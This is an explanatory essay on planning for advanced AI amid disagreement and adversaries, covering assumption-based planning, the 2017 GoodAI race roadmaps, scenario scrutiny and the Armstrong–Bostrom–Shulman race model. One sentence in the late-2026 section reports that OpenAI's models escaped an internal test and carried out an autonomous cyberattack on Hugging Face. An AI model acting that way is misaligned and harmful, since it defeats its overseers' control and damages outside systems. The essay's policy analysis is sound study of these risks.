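# Planning for advanced AI when actors disagree about its course and some are adversaries

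## The planning problem and its terms

Planning for advanced AI means choosing laws, investments, safeguards and agreements now for AI systems more capable than today's. Governments, AI companies and researchers all do this planning. They disagree about when such systems will arrive, how fast the systems will improve and how dangerous they will be. Some have reason to fear that others will break an agreement, steal the technology or attack with it. The subject draws on decision theory, which studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

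### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, collects eight and mostly uses a similar one, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) notes. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, players gave very different policy advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

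Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Regulators are interested in compute because outsiders can count chips and data centres more easily than ideas. But it is a crude measure, since two developers with equal compute can build very different systems.

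Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human level to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that slow takeoff would bring faster economic growth than any on record. One way to get a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research that yields better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

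### Where AI stands in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human professional nearly five hours. The length of tasks that models could complete at that rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace held through 2026, the length is now about sixteen hours, or two working days. Sarma and colleagues, who report these numbers, used language models to draft most of their study in late 2025, then checked every citation because the models sometimes invented papers.

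AI has also begun to contribute to its own development. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as its first that was "instrumental in creating itself". This is some way short of an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would require this kind of contribution. Developers also do not fully control their models. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety).

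When RAND published its study, some leaders of the top AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. They may be wrong, but a government that wants to test models before release, or to support workers displaced by AI, needs years to hire experts and pass laws.

### Why a forecast is not enough

Unlike forecasters, planners must act before they know whose view of advanced AI is right, and waiting to find out could leave them with nothing to decide. Sarma and colleagues conclude that experts with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisations, often reach very different views of timing and risk, and that they may keep disagreeing until events show who was right. They compare this to defence planning, where planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is.

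Waiting also has consequences. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, argues that inaction lets AI hardware spread, which makes later monitoring harder. Acting early has drawbacks too, and they are easier to overlook. A premature rule can favour large incumbents over start-ups, hamper the use of AI for defence and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to measure. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason for a planner to hurry.

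The other difference from ordinary forecasting is that people respond to the plan. A forecast about technology, unlike a weather forecast, can change what it predicts. The standard example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The chip industry adopted it as a schedule, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". AI forecasts may work in the same way. By 2025 Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. Each firm may be spending mainly because it fears falling behind the others, so the total is not necessarily evidence of informed confidence that powerful AI is near. A government that announces a crash programme to reach AGI by 2030 gives its rivals a reason to start one, which then makes the forecast behind the programme look better than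 it was.

### Three kinds of not knowing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" only for cases where people know, by calculation or from past records, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. An insurer, for example, cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to be grouped this way.

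Under risk, decision theory has a recipe. List the possible states of the world, s, and for each available action, a, compute

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability of a state and u(a, s) is the value of the result if the planner takes the action and that state obtains. Then take the action with the highest total, its expected utility. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this approach "predict-then-act". They grant that where its assumptions hold, it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision.

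Their subject was century-long environmental policy, where they thought the assumptions fail. They defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
- the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

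Each of these removes part of the formula, and AI policy faces all of them. Researchers disagree about the model, specifically whether automating AI research would speed it up enormously or run into shortages of hardware and data. They also assign very different probabilities to AGI by 2030. An official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast can still weigh security against innovation differently.

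Knight wrote that in a single, isolated decision, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act, because they turn their opinion into odds and treat those odds like any others. He thought a sensible person might regard a decision as wholly isolated only if it staked their entire fortune or life. Some people see the decision to build superintelligence this way. If they are right, it may matter little whether the uncertainty is measurable, and planners could choose a probability and act on it.

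Lempert and colleagues accept that a lone decision-maker might become confident in a particular set of probabilities, though they warn that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Their stronger argument is that long-term policy has many decision-makers, who all know which assumptions favour which policies and will each tend to choose the probabilities that support the position they already prefer. An AI company may be quite sure of its estimate, but that estimate can't settle which policy to adopt while the regulator or the Chinese government rejects it. Decision rules that don't require agreed probabilities are meant for this situation.

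Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about what other actors will do when the outcome depends on everyone's choices. It can remain even when everyone knows all the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a simple case in which Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right. Each gets 1 if they land on up-left or down-right, and 0 otherwise. They have the same interests, but Ann still cannot know what to do without knowing what Bob will do, which depends on what Bob expects of Ann. Two countries that would both prefer a joint pause to a race can be in a similar position, where each may race because it expects the other to.

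Real planners know much less than Ann does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four things a player may be unsure of: what the other players will do, what they are thinking, what they stand to gain, and which moves they have already made. All four occur in AI policy. A secret AI project, for example, leaves other players unsure which moves have been made.

Some people think strategic uncertainty needs no separate treatment. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that other people's acts, like chance events or natural disasters, are simply facts about an uncertain world, and that a rational agent has degrees of belief about them. That may well be right as a theory of rationality, but the planner's calculation is still harder than it looks, because a plan to build AGI first can change what a rival does in a way that an evacuation plan can't change a hurricane's course. The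 probabilities in the formula then depend on the planner's action, and the planner needs a theory of the rival to work out how.

### The beliefs that divide planners

Five beliefs do most of the work in separating one AI plan from another.

Actors disagree about when AGI will arrive. Forecasts range from a few years to mid-century or later, partly because people are predicting different things. A computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right, because the technology may exist in a laboratory long before it changes the economy. A planner who expects AGI soon has little use for an institution that takes a decade to build.

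Another factor is the speed of takeoff, which determines whether anyone can learn along the way. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems cause visible trouble first and governments adjust. If takeoff is fast, the decisive gains could happen inside a company before outsiders notice anything.

People also disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. The technical part of that problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes alignment as probably difficult, with no solution that deserves much confidence. If that is right, whoever wins a race to build advanced AI gets a system they cannot control. If alignment turns out to be easy, who wins matters far more than how fast the race goes.

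An intelligence explosion in a single project could make AI development winner-take-all, leaving every other project permanently behind. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, power shifted towards the countries that spread a new technology through their whole economy, and that being first to invent it mattered less. If the same holds for AI, a few months' lead at the frontier would be worth little. But Ding's cases do not include a technology that could speed up its own spread, and whether AI could do so is disputed.

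Finally, planners disagree about what rivals want. At a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry figures in the US Capitol in September 2025, panellists warned against seeing the United States and China as competitors in a symmetrical race to AGI. They said American firms stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which convened the meeting, the same panellists said US strategy cannot ignore China. If the panellists are right about China's priorities, an American push to reach AGI first could start the race its backers want to win. Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap in capability, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This doesn't show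 which goal China is pursuing, because spreading AI through industry requires good models just as much as reaching AGI first does.

These beliefs matter most in combination. Someone who expects AGI soon, a fast takeoff and a single winner will want to be that winner, but may want everybody to stop if they also believe that alignment is hard. This makes it appealing to write the beliefs down in roadmaps, which researchers tried at workshops on AI races in 2017.

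### Kinds of adversary

For planning purposes, an adversary is any actor that may defeat the plan, whether or not it means harm. A competing company often means no harm, but it can still release a model sooner and test it less, which puts pressure on a more careful developer to do the same. Any plan that relies on voluntary restraint therefore has to work even if a competitor declines to join.

A rival state has more options. It can fund its own developers, restrict exports, spy, sabotage, or put AI into its armed forces. It can also misjudge, so a plan can fail even if the rival never intended to attack. Participants at the Capitol meeting worried that governments would become so sensitive to apparent gaps in capability that one of them would miscalculate during a period of rapid progress.

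A signatory that runs a covert AI project while the honest parties slow down may end up further ahead than it would have been without an agreement. Counting chips helps inspectors catch such a project, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges in its commentary that AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit on one still allows progress through the other. A project with few chips and clever researchers is therefore hard for inspectors to detect.

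Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, gets the model without needing the chips and researchers that produced it. With enough hardware to run the model, the thief can use it without the developer's permission and strip out its safeguards. Theft is especially damaging to plans that depend on a lead. For example, a developer that is a year ahead might plan to spend six months of that year on safety work. If a rival copies the weights in the second month, the developer no longer has those six months.

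Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. The copier asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six firms based in China had done this on an industrial scale to American models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The warning comes from one side of a rivalry, but it suggests that securing the weights does not fully protect a lead.

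Criminal and terrorist groups differ from all of these because they are unlikely to build a leading model and need only access to one. Several speakers at the Capitol meeting feared that better reasoning in AI systems would let people without training work towards biological weapons. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, after which no company can cut off a user's access. A treaty among the few leading developers does not bind such groups, and a threat of retaliation may have no obvious target.

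One actor can fill several of these roles. A state might sign an agreement, break it and steal model weights to catch up. A plan that guards against only one of these moves encourages the state to try the others.

### Five strategies

Supporters of keeping the lead want the developer or country they trust most to stay ahead, so that it can set the terms and use some of its lead time for safety work. Supporters of a verified slowdown want the main competitors to slow down together, with checks that would detect cheating. Supporters of a halt want the world to agree to stop before anyone trains a dangerously capable system. Supporters of deterrence want states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance. Others want to prepare for many futures at once by choosing measures that would work acceptably well whichever beliefs about AI turn out to be true.

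## Roadmaps built from assumptions

Each of the five strategies depends on beliefs that may prove false. People who want to keep the lead assume that it is long enough to be useful, and people who want a verified slowdown assume that inspectors could detect cheating. In an assumption-based roadmap, a technique from military planning, planners write down such beliefs and attach actions to each.

### Assumption-Based Planning

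RAND researchers developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extending current trends into a most likely future. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) considered this approach reasonable for the Cold War, but thought that no single future was very likely after the Soviet empire collapsed. They proposed starting from the existing plan and identifying the assumptions behind it.

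They counted an assumption as important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. James Dewar, one of the team, renamed these load-bearing assumptions in a later book with the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The method has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event within the planning period could overturn them.
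3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that would show that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar illustrates shaping and hedging actions with a driver who has to get to a restaurant on Friday in an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether their car is free on Friday is a hedge. Hedges are harder to think of because the planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed. The RAND team therefore recommended writing a short description of a fictional world in which each assumption has failed, then replanning for that world.

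Finding vulnerable assumptions also takes imagination. For the Army's plans, the team asked colleagues to suppose that they had heard no news for 30 years and had to judge whether the Army's way of operating still suited the world. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions. Fourteen of the sixteen people who started the exercise finished it. Their questions revealed which changes they thought possible, such as the United Nations acquiring a serious military force, and the team then matched each change to an assumption it would break. Dewar and colleagues admit they had no systematic way to do this matching.

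A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. If a foreign army fields a weapon that defeats American missiles, the meaning is fairly clear. The United Nations' decision to send troops to Croatia was more ambiguous, because it may or may not have meant that the UN was taking over from the United States as the world's policeman.

No planner has the resources to take every shaping and hedging action at once, so the 1993 report includes a rule for timing. Planners first ask whether they will get warning that the assumption is failing. If the warning would come early enough for the action to take effect, the action can wait. If they expect no warning, it can wait only if they could complete it quickly after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

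The team's best illustration is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high, and they could fall if Western European countries dropped an informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West, and they listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev. The company hedged by working to cut the platform's cost and declining to buy other oil firms at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

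Stories like this are weak evidence because companies have little reason to publicise scenarios that led nowhere. Dewar concedes that nobody can directly measure how many surprises the method prevents, and offers an example of partial success. In late 2000, RAND planners told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed an endless boom. The market turned before the company had properly considered a downturn, so it was less surprised than it would have been, but still not ready.

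### Mapping the AI race

GoodAI, a Prague company that researches general AI, founded the AI Roadmap Institute to study and compare routes to safe human-level AI. On 29 May 2017 six people met at GoodAI's office to discuss how to stop a race to AGI from crowding out safety work. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) describe the meeting in *Avoiding the Precipice* and cite a formal model of such races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman as one source of their concern.

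The institute and GoodAI used two kinds of diagram. One runs down the page through time and groups the relevant actors, actions and risk factors around each state of affairs, to show who matters when. The other is a branching diagram in which each node is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. A reader can use it to follow one choice to its possible consequences.

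The group soon had trouble with timescales, because a roadmap for the next few years looks very different from one for the next century. They wondered what a roadmap would look like if AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 75% chance of taking between 15 and 400. They also worried that if developers hear too many false warnings that AGI is near, they may stop believing them and misjudge the danger from a rogue actor who is close to building it. They suggested that developers cooperate on safety problems that already exist in current systems, such as interpretability. This cooperation is an early example of a robust action, because developers can do it whatever date they expect for AGI.

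Fourteen people attended a second workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership report that it produced a map of three paths that AI might take:

- Transformative AGI changes society dramatically and fast, and probably leads to a race in which the winner takes all.
- "Swiss Army Knife" AGI is a collection of narrow expert systems that together amount to general ability. Different actors may control different components, so power is more evenly spread and competitors advance together.
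- Narrow AI keeps improving at particular tasks without bringing AGI any closer, and companies race to build the best system for each task.

They wrote that such maps can help people choose steps today towards "a beneficial future even under adversarial conditions and different beliefs". To show the different beliefs, they paired each assumption with one or more counter-assumptions. For example, one assumption is that AGI will take a large, well-funded project with heavy infrastructure. The counter-assumption is that a few key insights may be critical and could come from a small group.

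The pairs are useful because two people who disagree about a treaty can discover that the source of their disagreement is, for example, whether a small group could build AGI. But the workshop only partly justified the claim about choosing steps. Its participants listed things to do today, such as building trust and studying incentives, but didn't tie them to particular assumptions or say what would show that an assumption had failed. In RAND's terms, they had completed the first step and part of the second.

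GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) presents a fuller branching map, drawn from the viewpoint of an imaginary company, C1. Green marks good outcomes, red bad ones and orange those in between. In the first of three starting scenarios, C1 builds AGI while others are close behind, deploys it before testing is complete and loses control of it. If the system improves itself too fast, humanity cannot recover. If it improves more slowly, the disruption may frighten developers into forming a safety consortium that regains control.

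In the second scenario, developers take safety seriously but keep their research private. They may come to trust each other through small joint projects and eventually develop AGI together in a global body. If they stay secretive, several AGIs may appear at once, or C1 may hold a monopoly, and the outcome depends largely on the owners' intentions. In one branch, C1 loses interest in the world and leaves Earth unnoticed. In the third scenario, narrow AI gradually develops into AGI, and a consortium set up for narrow systems gives future AGI developers time to build trust.

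GoodAI concluded that collaboration is one of the keys to avoiding disaster, and that finding the right incentives for it remains one of the biggest challenges. The map is useful because it shows when cooperation could start. A consortium formed after C1 loses control has far fewer options than one formed around narrow AI years earlier. But the map is not independent evidence that collaboration helps avoid disaster, since Afanasjeva and colleagues had already recommended cooperation after the Prague meeting, and the same organisation drew the branches.

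### How the 2017 assumptions have fared

Nine years later, some of the Tokyo assumptions can be checked. The assumption about large projects matters most for arms control, because small projects would be hard to detect. It was open to question at the time. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues cited a count of 45 projects trying to build AGI and thought it unlikely but not impossible that even small actors could acquire the necessary resources.

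The leading systems have required enormous resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. The cost of training frontier systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, or roughly a thousandfold over the period. The Government Office for Science, in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report for British policymakers, found that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier.

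Following the leaders is much cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system that it had trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. The Tokyo group had allowed for something like this in a second counter-assumption, that small groups could add key insights to the work of bigger ones. Better algorithms also help. According to one estimate that Shah and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. So the assumption has held up well for the first developer to reach a given level but rather badly for those who follow, and a treaty has to deal with both.

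The group also assumed that AI would need large datasets rather than learn from a few examples or from virtual environments. This has mostly held for language models. But one version of DeepMind's Go program reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without using human games, so the need for data varies with the task.

The participants worked from the assumption that companies in 2017 were competing over narrow AI, and that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI might begin in about 15 years. A widely recognised race began sooner, but it is still unknown whether the winner will take all.

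The three paths have held up less well. The group expected broad, singular AGI to go with a single dominant winner and modular AGI to go with a balance of power. So far, developers have built general models that also call on outside tools, and several competitors have done so at about the same time. The Government Office for Science describes American leadership as contested since DeepSeek's release. This suggests that the group should have treated the type of AI and the type of race as separate questions. It does not refute the map, because the transformative system at the end of the first path may still be ahead.

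### A worked example: "no rival is within a year of us"

In 1987 RAND researchers found that a proposed Army doctrine relied on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. After they pointed this out, the Army revised the doctrine to state how important that lead was. A plan for AI could easily contain the same kind of unstated assumption.

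Suppose the US government expects American developers to spend most of a year making a powerful new model safe before they build the next one. The plan works only if no rival is within a year of them. This assumption is load-bearing, because if it is false, a rival may take the lead during the safety work. It is also vulnerable, because a rival could make faster progress, steal the model's weights or distil the model.

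A suitable signpost would be an independent estimate of the gap in months. The government should set the threshold well above twelve, perhaps at eighteen, so that the warning comes in time to act on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such estimates. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026), so by that measure the assumption had already failed.

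*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that another Chinese model, released in July, was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. This is weak support for the plan, because it concerns one kind of ability and doesn't show how many months behind the model is. Both evaluations also covered only models that their developers had released or announced, so neither would detect a better model that a rival is keeping to itself.

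Shaping actions would include protecting the weights, detecting distillation and restricting exports of advanced chips. Export restrictions may become less effective if AGI takes long enough for China to build its own chip supply. One hedge would be to prepare safety tests before the model exists, so that the essential ones take three months instead of twelve. Another would be to develop ways to verify a joint slowdown, in case the lead becomes too short for any developer to slow down alone.

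Under RAND's timing rule, protection against theft has to start now, even if the current estimate of the gap is comfortable, because theft may give no warning and a developer cannot secure its weights after someone has copied them. Preparing for a rival's ordinary progress can wait, because the rival's released models will probably give some warning.

The example also makes an unstated assumption about who "us" is. If "us" means the United States, the relevant rivals are abroad. If it means one company, the rivals include other American companies, which may be only weeks behind, and the plan first needs an agreement among the American companies.

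### Stated assumptions in a developer's plan

Shah and colleagues set out five assumptions on which Google DeepMind's technical safety plan rests. The plan is for what they call Exceptional AGI, a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than many definitions of AGI. For each assumption they give the evidence and explain how it affects their choice of safety methods:

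- Developers will continue within the current paradigm, in which systems learn and search using growing amounts of compute and data. The team therefore works on safety methods that fit today's training process.
- AI will not stop improving at human level. Unaided people will eventually be unable to supervise it, so AI systems must help with oversight.
- Timelines are uncertain, and powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. The safety measures must be ready for use at short notice.
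- Automated research might accelerate progress, so safety research may need automating as well.
- Capabilities will grow without large jumps relative to compute and research effort. The team can then test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next.

The evidence for these assumptions varies in strength. For the first, Shah and colleagues cite a detailed study that found a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be technically feasible by 2030. For the fifth, they searched for tasks where a smaller model could only guess but a larger one was more than 90% accurate. They found only a few, and in each case the larger model used about ten times more compute.

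Acceleration is harder to judge. They use a growth model in which A is the efficiency of AI software and c is a fixed stock of compute. If AI does all the research, then

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β),

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, each improvement more than pays for the next and growth keeps accelerating. In computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the middle estimates are above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also ignores the compute that experiments require, which makes it too optimistic, and holds the total stock of compute fixed, which makes it too pessimistic. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough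 to prepare for, and these numbers do not support more than that.

They also consider what would happen if the first assumption failed. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer fit and they would have to reconsider the whole approach. The second failure needs a hedge far more than the first, and Assumption-Based Planning is meant to bring out such differences.

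Elsewhere, the paper makes another assumption that is not among the five. Its plan for preventing misuse depends on dangerous abilities arising in frontier models that a few central developers produce. If such abilities came instead from combining components that anyone could rebuild, a malicious user could leave out the safeguards. This assumption may matter more for planning against adversaries than some of the five.

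Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers that would work as signposts here. Planners should revise assumptions of slow progress if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The first trigger is getting closer. According to METR figures in the Government Office for Science's scenarios, by February 2026 models could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, ahead of the trend of task length doubling every seven months.

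### Testing plans by writing scenarios

Scenario planning tests how a policy would perform in several possible futures. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, recommends it as a complement to forecasting, on the grounds that neither expertise nor forecasting methods have given reliable predictions about AI. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, ranging from a new AI winter (a long slump in the field) to an intelligence explosion. The British government's five scenarios also range from a slowdown to a takeoff. They leave out any British policy response so that officials can add their own and see what changes.

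The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes a different exercise, in which a policy's supporter writes a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. At each stage, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. If a country in the story could gain by cheating but doesn't, the writer has to explain why.

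The project's own experience is the best argument for the exercise. While drafting a scenario of what the US government should do, its researchers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform human programmers. They then realised that they had implicitly relied on verification technology, much of which did not exist, and that a robust agreement would be much harder without it. So they added an earlier crash programme to the scenario to develop the technology. This changed what they recommended governments do now, while there is still time to act.

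The same questions expose gaps in other strategies, such as "win the race", which doesn't specify what the winner would do with its lead. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what a country would do with a one-year lead in AGI. It could sabotage its rival's projects, license the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a different world.

A vivid story can also mislead, because people tend to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. A writer who has spent months on one future may forget how improbable it is. A scenario also doesn't show which details matter, so critics may attack a date when the argument depends on something else. The project's remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points, which brings scenario scrutiny closer to scenario planning.

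### What the maps leave out

Most of these maps don't include probabilities. This is an advantage where the parties could never agree on the numbers, and the Government Office for Science deliberately left likelihoods out of its report. But a government with money for only one hedge has to choose between preparing for stolen weights and preparing for a sudden takeoff, and it can hardly choose without some view of which is more likely. The RAND method also relies on judgments of likelihood. Dewar and colleagues advise planners with too many assumptions to drop the least risky ones, and define risk roughly as an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failure.

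The choice of branches is subjective, a point Afanasjeva and colleagues make about roadmapping in general. Everyone who answered the RAND team's questions about the Army worked at RAND. Dewar's remedy is to show outsiders the list of assumptions and invite them to add what is missing. This is difficult with AI because the people who know most about frontier systems often work for the companies whose plans are in question.

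Combinations of failed assumptions are a harder problem. M assumptions can fail in 2^M − 1 combinations, so ten assumptions give 1,023. RAND's answer was to examine each failure alone unless a combination clearly mattered. That may be sensible for an army, but in AI policy the important beliefs interact. For example, a short lead is a nuisance if alignment is easy but may be a disaster if it is hard. The British government built its first set of scenarios, in 2023, from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which could have left a dangerous future among the eight they rejected.

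Adversaries also adapt to the roadmap. The 1993 report warned that an opponent may fake a signpost, and there are many opportunities to do this in AI. A rival who knows that Washington will react when the gap falls below a year has a reason to keep its best model private. Shaping actions can also backfire. Chip controls meant to preserve a lead give the other side a stronger motive to make its own chips. GoodAI's roadmap includes C1's rivals mainly as branches that C1 may encounter. To work out how they would respond to C1's plan, a planner needs a model in which the rivals also make choices.

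## How a race affects safety in formal models

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how careful an AI developer would be if care slowed it down and a competitor might finish first. Their short paper was one source of the worry behind the 2017 workshops, and researchers have extended or disputed it in many later models of AI races.

### The basic model

In one formal model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's s is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

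A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues exclude values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Modelers then work out which safety levels would be in equilibrium. Real teams might reach an equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by cutting further.

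Chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and μ. Complete precautions always cost one unit of score, so a large μ means that skill usually decides the race and a small μ means that skimping often does. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, then each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or 1 if that is smaller. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If the two teams halved their enmity, both would take complete precautions.

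Greater enmity never makes the race safer in this model, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Extra teams can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Surprisingly, openness about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 4, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, about 8% if each team knows only its own, and about 23% if both capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and teams that learn they are nearly level both skimp on safety. At low enmity and low μ, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

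### Two teams that know how far apart they are

Suppose that the leader is ahead in capability by D and chooses safety S. The follower can win only if it skimps enough to make up the gap, which means choosing a safety level just below S − D. That is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e) × S. Undercutting pays when

S − D > (1 − e) × S, or equivalently S > D/e.

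The leader can therefore set its safety as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it goes higher, the follower undercuts it. At exactly D/e, the follower would have to cut its own safety to (1 − e) times the leader's to win, and would gain nothing by doing so. Armstrong and colleagues give the same value for the leader. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, obtain both teams' values as a limiting case of a more general model.

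With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would have the same effect, so a larger lead and lower enmity are substitutes in this model. The leader never has to cut its safety below the size of its lead (D), because at that level even a follower that takes no precautions can't overtake it.

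### A complacent rival

Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams share a correct view of the danger. The following extension drops that assumption. It is an illustration, not a result from their paper.

Suppose the follower believes that skimping is only d times as dangerous as it really is, so that it puts the chance of disaster at d × (1 − s) instead of 1 − s. The leader knows the true danger and also knows what the follower believes. The follower now undercuts when

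1 − d(1 − S + D) > (1 − e) × (1 − d(1 − S)).

The left side is what it expects from winning and the right side is what it expects from losing. Rearranging gives the most safety that the leader can afford:

S = D/e − (1 − d)/d,

with the same floor of D and ceiling of 1. Take a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.4 and d = 0.8, so that the follower underestimates the danger by a fifth. The leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The follower does this damage without winning, and the leader has not changed its mind about anything. To get back to 0.5 without persuading the follower, the leader would need a lead of 0.3.

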